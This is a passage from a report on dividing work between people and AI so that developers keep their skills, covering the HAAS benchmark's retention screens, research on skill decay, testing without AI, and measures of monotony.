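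The cap also depends on a task's risk, not its value. If risk is 0.2 and experience and process maturity are both 0.8, the budget is 0.80, so the cap doesn't apply even at L4. The task of coding business rules has no specific rule at any level, so if it had those scores, the AI could do all of it alone, although its depth of 0.70 might well make it high-value.

The forced modes at L3 cause a different problem, because supervised mode puts the AI in the lead. An autonomy cap would still let a developer lead the design of a new system with the AI's help, but the L3 rule for architecture design forbids this. L4 gives architecture design to people alone but keeps the AI in the lead on debugging. A rule meant to preserve debugging skill would require at least copilot mode, where the developer leads. Pelechano and colleagues mention such a rule for onboarding periods as an example, but the benchmark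 doesn't include it.

### The three screens

A separate part of HAAS applies the retention constraints through three screens that check simulation results. Each screen includes all the conditions of the one before it.

| Screen | Conditions it adds |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Enough quality; limited fatigue; limited deskilling risk; a minimum of human participation overall; no broken rules |
| Reasonable | Limited monotony; enough shared work, with a limit on high-value tasks that the AI does alone |
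| Responsible | A minimum human share in high-value work; shared execution of risky tasks |

Pelechano and colleagues call the screens "diagnostic rather than prescriptive". A simulation that fails the responsible screen still runs to the end, and the failure doesn't affect what the learning algorithm does. So in HAAS the capability-retention constraints only classify a way of working after the simulation has run. The rules can make a pass more likely, but even at L2 only 53 per cent of the runs in the main manufacturing test passed the responsible screen.

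The paper also gives no values for the minimum human share, the limit on autonomous high-value work or the cut-off for a risky task. Its table of parameters lists the algorithms' exploration settings, the rates of fatigue and recovery, and the limit on the AI's share in copilot mode. Without the missing values, a reader can't tell whether "responsible" means that people do 10 per cent of the high-value work or 50 per cent, and can't recheck the results against a stricter standard.

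### The constraints as inequalities

The following inequalities are reconstructed from the verbal definitions in Pelechano and colleagues' paper, which does not use this notation or these thresholds. Let *V* be the set of *n* high-value tasks in a period, *R* the set of risky tasks, and *h*ⱼ the human share of task *j*.

- Cap on autonomous high-value work: (number of tasks in *V* with *h*ⱼ = 0) / *n* ≤ *A*
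- Minimum human share: (sum of *h*ⱼ over *V*) / *n* ≥ *H*
- Shared execution: 0 < *h*ⱼ < 1 for every task in *R*

The clinics' manager lets the AI do two of the eight high-value tasks alone (*A* = 0.25) and wants people to do 40 per cent of the work (*H* = 0.40). If a developer's hour costs the same on every task, only the minimum share affects the cost. The AI could do two safe tasks alone while people did 53 per cent of each of the other six, including the two risky ones. That plan meets all three limits and still costs €1,696.

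The second inequality counts all tasks equally, which invites an obvious trick. Suppose four of the tasks take two hours each and the other four take twenty. If developers do the small ones and the AI does the large ones, the human share is 50 per cent by number of tasks but only 9 per cent by hours. Weighting each task by its hours prevents this:

(sum of *w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ over *V*) / (sum of *w*ⱼ over *V*) ≥ *H*

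The weights *w*ⱼ should be the hours the work would take a person, fixed in advance. If the weights were the actual hours worked, the human share would rise whenever a developer worked slowly.

The paper requires people to keep "a minimum share of participation in high-value work", but "participation" is ambiguous. It could mean people's average share of the work or the fraction of tasks in which they take any part. If the AI leads all eight tasks and a developer does a tenth of each, the developer's participation is 10 per cent under the first definition and 100 per cent under the second.

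The paper also describes the limit on risky tasks in two ways. The main definition requires shared execution, as in the inequality above. An appendix note describes it as "minimum human retention in high-value and risky tasks", which a person working alone would satisfy. If shared execution is required, L4, the most cautious level of governance, violates a condition of the responsible screen, because its rules give some of the most critical work to people alone.

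### How much work each mode leaves people

HAAS calculates the human share within a shared mode from the nature of the task and the person's fatigue. In supervised mode, the formula is:

human share = 0.35 × (*a* + *i*) / 2 − 0.50 × (fatigue above 0.65)

The framework then raises any result below 0.10 to 0.10 and lowers any above 0.40 to 0.40. The upper limit has no effect, because the formula can't give more than 0.35. So a team that does all its high-value work in supervised mode can't reach a 40 per cent human share, whatever the tasks are.

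In practice, the formula would fall well short of the 40 per cent minimum. It would give a rested developer 20 per cent of the work of finding the root cause of a fault, compared with 80 per cent in copilot mode. If all eight high-value tasks were like this one, the manager would need copilot mode for three of them to meet the minimum, since two would bring the average to only 35 per cent.

The supervised formula doesn't include technical depth. A technically demanding task with a clear specification and little human contact, scoring 0.2 on both ambiguity and interaction, leaves the person with the minimum 10 per cent, which still counts as shared execution. If moving the patient records were such a task, a developer could satisfy the rule on risky work with six minutes of checking for every hour of the job.

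Fatigue reduces the human share further. At a fatigue of 0.90, the developer's share of the supervised root-cause task drops from 20 to 10 per cent. One of the paper's example rules forces autonomous mode when fatigue exceeds 0.90. Pelechano and colleagues label this rule a safety exception for someone who can no longer work, and they don't use it in the benchmark.

An exhausted developer shouldn't move patient records, but instead of letting the AI do it alone, the manager could wait until morning or ask someone else. HAAS has neither option because it includes only one person and decides only how to divide the current task. The fatigue exception might also apply often, since average fatigue exceeds 0.90 in some simulated settings. If fatigue can override a retention constraint, the constraint should at least require the team to make up the lost practice later.

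### Enforcing a minimum share

An autonomy cap is easy to enforce because the manager can apply it to each task separately. A minimum human share is measured across all the high-value work in a period, so someone has to keep a running total.

For the clinics' team, a 40 per cent minimum across eight equal tasks means people must do the equivalent of 3.2 tasks. If the AI does the first four alone, people must do 80 per cent of the work on the remaining four. If it also does the fifth alone, the minimum cannot be met, because only three tasks remain. To enforce the minimum, a rule engine would have to exclude any mode that made it unreachable. HAAS applies its rules to one task at a time and keeps no running total of human work.

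A monthly minimum alone would let human work pile up at the end of the month, when developers may be busiest. A weekly minimum would spread the work out but would be harder to meet in a week with only one or two high-value tasks. Any hard minimum also needs a provision for when it can't be met, for example because two of a team's four developers are ill.

### Floors or penalties

Instead of enforcing a minimum, the manager could penalise falling short of it, either through the team's budget or in the reward that a learning algorithm is designed to maximise. The form of the penalty matters as much as its size.

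A flat charge on every hour of AI work still produces the all-or-nothing choice. At €47 an hour the AI does all the work, and at €49 it does none. A charge that grows with the square of the shortfall can produce a mixture. Suppose the manager adds a charge of *k*(0.4 − *h*)² euros for each hour of high-value work whenever the human share *h* is below 0.4. The cheapest human share is then 0.4 − 24/*k*, which stays below 0.4 however large *k* is. People do 20 per cent of the work when *k* = 120 and 30 per cent when *k* = 240.

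The result also depends on the size of the AI's advantage. If a better AI widened the gap from €48 to €72 an hour, the human share with *k* = 240 would fall from 30 to 25 per cent, while a fixed minimum would keep it at 40 per cent but cost more. The penalties that Huang and Vishnoi analyse have the same weakness, since they have to grow as the AI improves. If the skill is essential to the clinics, the manager should fix the amount of practice and let the cost vary.

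A flat charge on only the shortfall works like a minimum. If it exceeds €48 for each missing hour of human work, the cheapest plan is for people to do exactly 40 per cent of the work. In an emergency, the team can still miss the target and pay. A charge may therefore be better than a strict minimum when occasional lapses do little harm, provided that it is a real financial cost to the person who divides the work.

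The well-being score in HAAS includes an "exclusion" signal, a penalty that rises with the fraction of high-value tasks the AI does alone. Exclusion has a weight of 0.10 within well-being, and well-being has a weight of 0.40 within the reward, so excluding people from all high-value work lowers the reward by at most 0.04. A quality improvement of 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1, would offset that. Fatigue can lower the reward by up to 0.14, and human work adds to fatigue, so the well-being score may still favor giving work to the AI overall.

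The signal also disappears as soon as a person takes any part in a task. It pushes the algorithm slightly towards replacing autonomous work with supervised work, but not towards raising a developer's share from 10 per cent to 40.

### Reserving whole tasks

A team can avoid measuring shares of work by reserving particular tasks for people. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes working rules for teams that plan in short cycles, as many software teams do. Each task is labelled before work begins, either as "AI-restricted", meaning that people do it without AI, or as one of four tiers that range from AI assistance to AI working independently within set limits.

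The label depends on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has done on that type of task before. If an error would do serious harm, the AI may do the task only if the task is well defined, easy to verify and of a type the AI has already done well, and a person must then review all of the work. Tasks with that potential for harm go to people alone if they are poorly defined, hard to verify or new to the AI. Bara therefore sometimes requires human-only work, which the strict version of HAAS's third limit forbids.

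To keep people competent, the team must also schedule periodic human-only cycles for every type of task it delegates beyond assistance. In Bara's invented example, a developer says at a review meeting that they haven't written a unit test from scratch in three months, and the team schedules a cycle of testing without AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly proposes giving people some tasks to maintain their skills.

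This kind of rule is easier to check than a percentage. The planning board shows whether a developer did a labelled task, and nobody has to decide whether a review amounted to 10 or 20 per cent of the work. The rule also protects a specific skill. The clinics' developers could meet a 40 per cent minimum every month without ever restoring a patient record, but a human-only cycle for restoring records would make someone do it.

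Bara does not specify how often these cycles should happen or who should take part. The framework does set numbers for moving a type of task between tiers. A team needs three good cycles to move it from the first tier to the second, five more for the third and eight more for the fourth, while any team member can move a task back down at once. Bara describes such thresholds as informed estimates that still need calibration, and has not tested the framework in the field. The manager could specify the skill, the people and the interval by writing "each developer restores a test copy of the records by hand once a quarter", but the interval would still be a guess until someone measured how quickly the skill fades.

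## How is deskilling measured?

An organisation can measure how much practice people get or what they can do without the AI. Practice is easier to measure because the planning board already shows who did what, whereas testing ability means taking people off their work. But a manager can't detect deskilling from practice records without knowing how much practice the skill needs, and the manager of the clinics' team doesn't know that yet.

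Large records of AI use also don't show whether people could do the tasks alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* makes this point about Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on more than four million conversations with its assistant and shows which tasks people bring to it.

### The deskilling signal in HAAS

HAAS infers deskilling only from the AI's share of the work. If the AI does more than 80 per cent of the work for three cycles in a row, the simulated person starts to lose 0.003 of skill per cycle, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pelechano and colleagues describe such figures as plausible defaults, not estimates from data.

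The main simulations last eight cycles. The loss can begin in the third cycle at the earliest, so it applies at most six times and adds up to at most 0.018. Deskilling has a weight of 0.25 in the well-being score, which has a weight of 0.40 in the reward that the learning algorithm maximises. The largest possible effect on the reward is therefore:

0.018 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.0018

Fatigue affects the reward far more than deskilling does. In the software simulations, average fatigue is 0.73 when the algorithm allocates work without rules and 0.12 when the AI does everything. That difference changes the reward by about 0.085, which is 47 times the largest deskilling penalty. The penalty would take about 285 cycles to grow that large, or more than five years if a cycle is a week.

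Pelechano and colleagues also ran the simulator with one part removed at a time. Removing the deskilling signal left quality, fatigue and regret unchanged to the last reported digit in both software and manufacturing. Regret is the total reward lost compared with giving each task to whichever of the person or the AI would have done better alone. The average cost in software fell from €790.5 to €790.4.

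They conclude that deskilling is a long-horizon signal in their benchmark. But even over 16 cycles, the longest horizon they tested, the signal could change the reward by at most 0.0042. The null result follows from this small penalty, so it isn't evidence that real skill loss is slow. The signal also probably seldom switched on. Under the moderate rules in the test, people did an average of 29 per cent of the work in software and 36 per cent in manufacturing, which keeps the AI's average share well below 80 per cent.

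The threshold also has a large loophole. If the AI does all the work for two cycles and 79 per cent in the third, its average share is 93 per cent, but a person could repeat that pattern for years without the simulator recording any deskilling.

### Exclusion from high-value work

HAAS has a separate exclusion signal that rises with the share of high-value tasks the AI does alone in the current cycle, so it depends on which tasks the AI does and not just on how many.

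Suppose the clinics' AI does 15 of the month's 20 tasks alone. If the developers keep five of the eight high-value tasks, exclusion is 0.375, but if they keep five routine tasks, exclusion is 1. The deskilling signal is zero in both cases because the AI does 75 per cent of the work.

Exclusion is probably the better indicator of lost learning, because people learn particular skills from particular tasks. Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots and found they were better at handling the aircraft than at the thinking manual flight requires, a difference that their total workload would not have shown. Exclusion also has no threshold or waiting period. It can lower the reward by 0.04 in a single cycle, about 22 times as much as deskilling can over eight cycles.

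A developer who has done no high-value work for a year gets the same exclusion score as one who missed out only this month. The simulation also never lowers a developer's skill because of exclusion. A manager who wanted a more useful measure could record, for each developer and each skill, how long it has been since they last did the work themselves.

### Learning and forgetting curves

Estimating how much skill people lose during time away from a task requires a curve relating the two. Production researchers have long used learning curves to describe how workers speed up with practice. Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay (2020), in *Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies*, timed 20 people on six LEGO assembly tasks, five times each. Average times fell exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their scheduling algorithm updates each worker's curve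 after every task, so it can use ordinary production records to estimate how quickly a particular person improves.

An exponential learning curve has this form:

time = *m* + (*f* − *m*) × e^(−*kx*)

Here *f* is the time a person takes on the first attempt, *m* is the best time they could reach, *k* is how fast they learn and *x* is their experience, counted in repetitions. A simple way to add forgetting is to halve *x* after a certain number of months without practice.

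Suppose restoring the patient records takes a developer 10 hours the first time and 4 hours at best, with *k* = 0.3, and experience halves every six months. With these invented figures, the curve predicts the following times for two developers, one of whom has practised much more:

| Time since last practice | After 8 restorations | After 20 restorations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 hours | 4.0 hours |
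| Six months | 5.8 hours | 4.3 hours |
| One year | 7.3 hours | 5.3 hours |

The two developers differ by only half an hour while they are in practice, but by two hours a year later. Practice beyond initial mastery, known as overlearning, barely affects test results at the time but helps preserve the skill afterwards. So a manager who tests people only while they are in practice can't tell who will need a refresher first.

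A scheduler can estimate such a curve only for work that people still do. Liu and colleagues designed their algorithm to try workers on unfamiliar tasks, even when that may be slower, to find out what each worker is good at. A scheduler that always gives record restoration to the AI collects no data on how slow the developers have become at it.

### What research on skill decay has found

Psychologists have combined the results of many studies that test people at the end of training and again after a period without using the skill. They express the loss in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average trainee from the middle of the group's original scores to about the 16th percentile.

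The best-known of these reviews, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), covers physical and cognitive tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* covers training relevant to workplaces. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is much larger but covers only skills with a physical component, such as resuscitating a patient.

| Skills covered | Evidence | Loss in standard deviations |
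|---|---|---|
| Physical and cognitive tasks | 189 data points from 53 articles | 0.01 within a day; 1.40 after more than a year |
| Workplace training | 111 effects from 35 manuscripts | 0.08 within a day; 0.24 to 0.84 after longer periods |
| Skills with a physical component | 1,344 effects from 457 reports | Grows by 0.06 to 0.08 per month |

Skill loss also depends on the type of task. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. In the review of workplace training, people lost the most skill on tasks with moderate cognitive demands and minimal physical demands. Both results suggest that software developers may be relatively prone to skill loss, since their work is mostly cognitive.

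Accuracy also seems to fade faster than speed. According to *Procedural skill retention and decay*, people lose half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without use, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. A curve that uses only completion times could therefore miss the more dangerous loss. A developer might restore the records nearly as fast as before but leave some corrupted.

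A rule about AI can't use these figures directly as its forgetting rate. Most of the studies tested people who had recently learned a skill and then stopped using it, often for only days or weeks. About half of Arthur and colleagues' data points covered a week or less, and 2 per cent covered more than a year. An experienced developer who reviews the AI's code has had much more practice than those people and still has some contact with the work. The workplace review also found no clear linear relationship between time without use and the amount lost, so multiplying a monthly rate by the number of months may mislead.

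HAAS assumes slow skill loss compared with what the reviews found. At its rate of 0.003 per cycle, losing half of a skill would take more than three years if a cycle is a week. That might be realistic for experienced people who keep some contact with the work, but the reviews do not directly support it.

*The enrichment paradox* fits a forgetting rate to each of its four fields. The rates range from 0.002 to 0.047, a 25-fold difference that the paper attributes mainly to how firmly people had learned each skill. But part of the difference comes from the units, because the highest rate is a loss per 90-minute mathematics session and the rate for the Polish doctors is a loss per week.

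### Testing people without the AI

Asking people whether their skills have faded is the easiest way to measure deskilling and probably the worst. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* notes that professionals may not know how much skill they have lost and often play it down. The study therefore used questions about skill maintenance instead, which again measure exposure.

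Singh and colleagues suggest measuring skill on holdout tasks, which people do without AI, and on tasks they take over when the AI fails. Takeovers need no extra planning, but they are not a representative sample of the work. Gan and Gan point out that a difficult task or a change in the system can cause both the AI's failure and the person's poor performance.

Holdout tasks have to be comparable with the work people do with AI. A pilot analysis in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* compared 181 university students' scores on assignments that allowed AI with their scores on supervised exams that didn't. The students scored much higher on the assignments, but the exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap could not be used to measure AI's effect on their learning.

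Short tests are also noisy, so a manager shouldn't conclude much from one bad result. Suppose a developer normally finds 70 per cent of the errors that a colleague plants in code. In a test with ten errors, the developer will find five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time by chance alone. Over four such tests, the chance of finding half or fewer of the forty errors drops below 1 per cent.

A test should record how long people take as well as how well they do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the Polish colonoscopy study did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors spent examining the bowel while drawing the camera out. Without those times, readers can't tell whether the doctors had become worse at spotting adenomas or had spent less time looking. Similarly, if the instructions for one test reward speed and those for the next reward accuracy, a change in scores may reflect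 a change in what people were trying to do.

A timed recovery drill is the closest test of the ability to take over after a failure. A colleague breaks a copy of the booking system, and the developer must find the fault and restore service without the AI. The first attempt counts most, because people relearn quickly. In the earlier example, the developer with eight restorations takes 7.3 hours on the first attempt after a year away but averages 6.0 hours over five attempts in quick succession. In a real outage, the clinics would wait 7.3 hours. Timing the later attempts is still useful because it shows how fast the skill comes back.

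### A profile instead of a score

Even a good drill tests only some of the skills a person may need. Trifonov and Levit argue that retained capability has several dimensions: understanding, justification, error detection, recovery, and adaptation to new problems. A person may understand a result the AI helped produce but be unable to reconstruct it.

The table gives a possible test of each for the clinics' team, with invented scores out of 100 for two developers.

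| Dimension | Test without the AI | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Explain how the booking rules work | 90 | 70 |
| Justification | Defend a design choice against an alternative | 90 | 75 |
| Error detection | Find planted errors in a change | 80 | 65 |
| Recovery | Restore a test copy of the records | 30 | 75 |
| Adaptation | Fix a kind of fault the team has not seen before | 60 | 65 |

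Both developers average 70, but only Developer B should be on call during an outage. The manager would do better to set a pass mark for each ability the team depends on than for the average.

Testing all five dimensions takes more time and may not be necessary. Trifonov and Levit treat the profile as provisional and propose testing whether a common factor underlies the dimensions. If people's scores on all five tended to rise and fall together, one short test would be enough.

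### Newcomers and teams

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is the most visible of the harms it considers because a person's earlier results show what they could once do. That holds only if someone tested them earlier.

Repeated tests can't reveal never-skilling, because a newcomer's scores may rise every quarter and still be far below what they would have been with more practice. A large company could randomly assign some newcomers to do more of the work themselves, then compare their scores with those of the other newcomers. It could also compare newcomers with earlier recruits at the same stage, though the recruits and the job may have changed. The clinics have only one newcomer, so the manager can only set a fixed standard, such as restoring a test copy of the records alone by the end of the first year.

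A team's average score doesn't show whether anyone on the team can do the task. If one developer scores 100 on recovery and the other three score 20, the average is 40, the same as if all four scored 40. The first team can restore the records unless its top scorer is away, but the second may not be able to restore them at all. Counting the people who pass is more informative. If each developer is away 10 per cent of the time and absences are independent, having a second capable developer reduces the time when nobody can restore the records from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

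Individual tests also miss what people can do together. Two developers who would each fail the drill alone might pass it together if one knows the database and the other knows the backups. Riva and colleagues suggest assessing an organisation separately from its members, by checking whether knowledge passes between teams and remains when people leave. The manager could approximate this by running a team drill without the most experienced developer.

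### Setting a participation floor from data

To base a minimum human share on evidence, an organisation has to link exposure to ability for the same people over time. For each person and each skill worth protecting, it would need to record:

- how many hours they practised, and which parts of the task they did themselves
- how they performed without the AI before the current division of work began, and at regular intervals afterwards
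- how long each test took and how hard it was
- what training they had, and which AI system they were using

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* proposes recording who did the planning, generation, monitoring, verification and correction in a task. It also warns against labelling such records automatically without checking the labels. Two people who sorted job tasks for the paper by the type of thinking required agreed well (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but a shortcut based on each task's main verb agreed with them only moderately (0.49).

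These records can't show how much practice is enough if everyone practises the same amount. If people choose how much to practise, the keenest may practise most, and they might have kept their skills anyway. The organisation should therefore assign people different amounts of practice at random.

Suppose a large software company does this for fault-finding and gets the following invented results:

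| Practice per quarter | Average change in test score |
|---|---|
| None | −12 |
| 5 hours | −6 |
| 10 hours | 0 |
| 15 hours | +6 |

Ten hours of practice a quarter keeps a developer's fault-finding skill steady. If the work that uses this skill comes to 40 hours per developer each quarter, the minimum human share should be 25 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true break-even point might be anywhere from 7 to 14 hours, so a cautious company would set the minimum at 35 per cent, or 14 of the 40 hours. Newcomers would need more than that because they have to improve.

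Real results would rarely be this clear. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* estimates that a study of students would need thousands of participants to detect effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting larger effects takes fewer people, but four developers are too few for almost any statistical estimate. The paper also recommends that the people who grade students not control such measurements. The equivalent at work would be to keep test results out of pay decisions, since developers might otherwise rehearse for the test instead of practising the skill.

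A small team can still set a minimum by trial and error. The manager could start from a guess, test each developer every quarter, and raise the minimum for anyone who repeatedly fails. This would show whether the current minimum is enough for those four people, though not how fast they forget. It would also go further than aviation, where, according to Gan and Gan, the regulator encouraged manual practice without measuring it.

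## What does monotony measure, and how does it bear on skill?

AI can take the varied part of a job and leave people with repetitive checking. Suppose the clinics' AI designs features, traces faults and writes tests, while a developer approves forty small changes a day. The developer takes part in every task but does one thing instead of several. They may lose the skills they no longer use, and may get bored and check carelessly. The manager might use a monotony measure to spot either problem early, but existing measures record quite different things.

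### Monotony in HAAS

Pelechano and colleagues define monotony as the fraction of the last five tasks that went to the same agent without a change of collaboration mode. Two invented schedules illustrate this measure.

One developer solved five design problems without AI: new booking rules, a reminder service, a waiting list, access rights for visiting doctors and a reporting tool. The monotony score is 1, the maximum, because the same person solved all five in the same mode.

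A colleague checks five almost identical changes to the wording of appointment reminders. The AI makes three of the changes and the colleague approves them, which counts as supervised mode. Between those three tasks, the colleague and the AI split the checking of the other two changes equally, which counts as peer mode. Only three of the five tasks share a mode, so the monotony score is at most 0.6.

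The measure therefore reflects variety in who does the work and how they share it, not what the tasks involve or whether anyone is bored. If the AI does all five tasks alone, the score is also 1, even though there is no human work that could be monotonous.

HAAS already scores every task for repetitiveness, so it could measure monotony by averaging that score over the tasks a person does. This would still miss some monotony, because approving the AI's work can be repetitive even when the task itself is varied. For example, finding the root cause of a fault scores only 0.10 for repetitiveness, but a developer who approves the AI's diagnoses all day may find the work very dull.

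The definition matters because monotony can lower the reward for HAAS's learning algorithm by up to 0.08. That is twice the largest penalty for excluding people from high-value work, and 44 times the largest deskilling penalty over eight cycles. Suppose a developer has been doing only design problems, four per cycle. If the algorithm assigns one to the AI instead, monotony falls from 1 to 0.8, which adds 0.016 to the reward. Exclusion rises to 0.25, which subtracts at most 0.01. On these two signals alone, the reward rises when the algorithm moves a design problem from the developer to the AI.

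It would gain slightly more by sharing the problem in copilot mode, which has no exclusion penalty. Either way, the measure counts against long stretches of human-only work, including the human-only cycles that Bara recommends to keep people competent.

### Asking people and observing their work

Older measures look at the work itself. Hackman and Oldham (1974), in *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, provide a questionnaire for workers and a separate rating form for supervisors or outside observers. One of the qualities they rate is skill variety, meaning how far a job calls for different activities that use different skills. In their theory, skill variety contributes to a job's motivating potential:

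motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Task identity means completing a whole piece of work, and task significance means how much the work affects other people. Each rating runs from 1 to 7.

The combined score can hide a loss of variety. Suppose a developer's job scores 6 for variety, 5 for identity, 7 for significance, 5 for autonomy and 4 for feedback, which gives a motivating potential of 120. The AI then takes over most kinds of task, and variety falls to 3. If the AI's tests also give the developer quicker feedback and that rating rises to 5, motivating potential increases to 125. A manager concerned about skill should therefore look at the variety rating separately.

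People's reports of monotony also differ from what observers find. *Objective and Subjective Work Monotony* (Melamed, Ben-Avi and colleagues, 1995) studied 1,278 blue-collar workers. Their feelings of monotony were only moderately related to whether their work was repetitive or gave them too little to do. Job satisfaction and psychological distress were related mainly to the feeling of monotony, while sickness absence was related equally to the feeling and to the actual conditions. Repetitive work with short cycles had the greatest impact.

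These associations don't prove that monotony caused the distress or the absence, but they are a good reason to measure both the work and how people feel about it. In *Repetitive work, work underload and coronary heart disease risk factors*, the same researchers graded repetitive work at three levels and treated underload, or having too little to do, as a separate condition. AI could make a developer's work repetitive by leaving them to approve changes all day, or cause underload by leaving them to wait until it needs help.

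Here is how the measures would probably rate the two schedules from earlier:

| Measure | Five design problems, done alone | Five near-identical checks, in two modes |
|---|---|---|
| HAAS monotony | 1 | 0.6 at most |
| Skill variety | High | Low |
| Observed repetition | Low | High |
| Reported monotony | Probably low | Probably high |

HAAS ranks the two schedules the opposite way from the other three measures.

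### Scheduling for boredom and skill together

Factories often move workers between jobs to relieve boredom, but they then have to learn each new job and may forget the old one. *Modeling job rotation in manufacturing systems* (Azizi, Zolfaghari and Liang, 2010) includes both effects in one scheduling model. Azizi's doctoral thesis, *Manufacturing Productivity Improvement* (2009), gives a worked example with two workers, two workstations and 120 units of time.

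Each worker's skill at a station follows a learning curve, then fades exponentially once the worker leaves. Motivation climbs after a move, reaches a peak and then decays as boredom sets in. The schedule should minimise lost production, which the model calculates for each worker at each moment:

lost production = α × skill shortfall + (1 − α) × motivation shortfall

Each shortfall is a fraction of the highest level a worker can reach, and α sets how much skill matters compared with motivation. With equal weights, the two workers lose 75.6 units of production if they never swap stations, but only 23.6 if they swap every eight time units from time 33 onwards. When skill has a weight of 0.9, frequent swapping instead raises the loss from 20.1 to 33.1.

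Azizi reports these weighted totals for several values of α, which is enough to work out the two shortfalls separately. Without the weights, they add up as follows, out of a possible 240 units each:

| Schedule | Skill shortfall | Motivation shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Never swap | 6 | 145 |
| Swap once, after time 41 | 13 | 83 |
| Swap after time 41 and back after time 49 | 14 | 70 |
| Swap every eight units from time 33 | 35 | 12 |

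Frequent swapping removes more than 90 per cent of the motivation shortfall but makes the skill shortfall almost six times as large. It is the better schedule unless skill is weighted above about 0.82.

That threshold depends on invented rates, and the rate for boredom is severe. If never moved, one of the two workers ends up with about 2 per cent of their peak motivation. Few real workers would lose interest that completely, so the example probably exaggerates the benefit of rotation. The rates also differ between the workers. During eight time units away from a station, one loses 14 per cent of the skill and the other 45 per cent, so a rotation that suits one could be too slow for the other.

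The model undervalues rotation in one respect. It counts only the skill a worker needs at their current station, so it omits the benefit of having two people who can each run both stations. That benefit could be the clinics' main reason to rotate. If two developers take turns maintaining the records database, the work may go more slowly, but either can restore the database when the other is away.

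Azizi also tries to estimate boredom, using a network of probabilities that links it to likely causes (working conditions, personality and health) and likely symptoms, such as absenteeism, accidents and uneven performance. For one hypothetical employee, the estimated chance of high boredom stays at about 60 per cent without other information, but swings between 80 and 45 per cent if the employee's absenteeism alternates between high and low. This might help a manager whose staff won't admit to being bored, but people miss work for many other reasons, and Azizi tested the network only on scenarios.

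### Boredom after working with AI

The best experimental evidence on AI and boredom comes from Wu and colleagues (2025), who ran four experiments with 3,562 participants. According to *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025), the tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both unaided.

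Work done with ChatGPT was better, but Trifonov and Levit note that the gains did not consistently carry over to the solo task. Participants who had used ChatGPT also reported an 11 per cent fall in intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) and a 20 per cent rise in boredom. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less in charge of the work and so less connected to it.

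These results fit poorly with HAAS's definition of monotony. By that definition, the participants who worked alone twice had the more monotonous schedule, yet boredom rose among those who changed mode. Going from AI-assisted to solo work may have made the solo task seem tedious by comparison.

The researchers advise employers to rotate people between AI-assisted and independent tasks. But in the experiments, boredom rose after this kind of switch. Regular rotation might work better than a single switch if people get used to it, but the experiments didn't test that.

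The experiments don't show any loss of skill either. The risk is that people who find solo work boring after using AI will avoid it and get out of practice. The clinics' manager should expect some reluctance on AI-free days, but shouldn't take it as a sign that the developers have nothing left to practise.

### Does AI leave people with more varied work?

WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* describes a survey in which people generally used AI for the easier parts of their jobs, which let them concentrate on the harder ones. Those who saw AI as a complement to their work put in more effort than before, but those who saw it as a substitute did not.

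In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, reported by Channel Dive, about half of respondents said they had shifted from doing work themselves to managing and directing AI. More than two-thirds of AI users were more satisfied with their jobs, but 41 per cent struggled with the burden of overseeing AI. Satisfaction is a poor measure of variety, since someone may be happier just because the work is easier.

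The effect probably depends on which part of the work people keep. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* finds that taking a passive role in the early stages of creative work can reduce both people's satisfaction and the quality of the work. These losses may be larger for stronger writers. If this also holds for software, the clinics' best developer would lose the most by only approving designs.

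AI can also give people more kinds of work than they can handle. Digital Watch's *Workers voice concern over AI-driven workplace change* mentions research in which workers who voluntarily adopted AI ended up with more multitasking, wider responsibilities and burnout. Their work may well have become more varied, but someone who keeps switching between unfinished tasks may get little practice at any of them.

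Firms may also respond by narrowing jobs, even when workers keep the same tasks, though this possibility comes from a theoretical model by Fahn and colleagues. *Humans in the Loop (2026)*, a study of more than twenty companies, describes AI's effect on job quality as still largely unclear.

None of these sources directly measures how varied people's work was before and after AI. People with varied jobs may be more likely to adopt AI, so comparing users with non-users wouldn't show whether AI changed how varied their work is. The clinics' manager could get a better answer by having an outside observer rate the developers' skill variety once now and once in six months.

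### Boredom and careless checking

Monotony is a particular problem for checking. Bainbridge pointed out that even highly motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If one in fifty of the AI's changes contains an error, a developer who approves forty a day will see fewer than one error a day on average. As the AI improves, errors become rarer, which makes it harder for the developer to stay alert.

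Boredom may not be the only cause of missed errors, because sustained attention is also tiring. Pelechano and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Warm and colleagues, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. Yet HAAS gives a bonus for shared work, including supervised work, when it predicts that sharing the task will tire the person less than doing it alone. That prediction may be right for a developer who reads one difficult change carefully, but it is doubtful for one who has to stay alert through a whole day of approvals.

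A lapse in attention can look like lost skill. To tell them apart, the manager could test a developer on planted errors first thing in the morning and again after two hours of approvals. If, over several days, the developer consistently finds eight out of ten in the morning and five after the approvals, the skill is still there. Shorter review sessions would then help more than extra coding practice. If the developer used to find eight in the morning but now finds only five, lost skill is more likely.

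### Variety and practice

Variety helps people build a broad range of skills, but they need repetition to get good at each one and keep it. The invented learning curve for restoring patient records, which falls from 10 hours towards 4 with practice, shows the trade-off. Suppose a developer has time for eight practice sessions a year, and eight different recovery tasks all follow this curve.

| Practice | Time needed for the next recovery |
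|---|---|
| Each of the eight tasks once | 8.4 hours for any of them |
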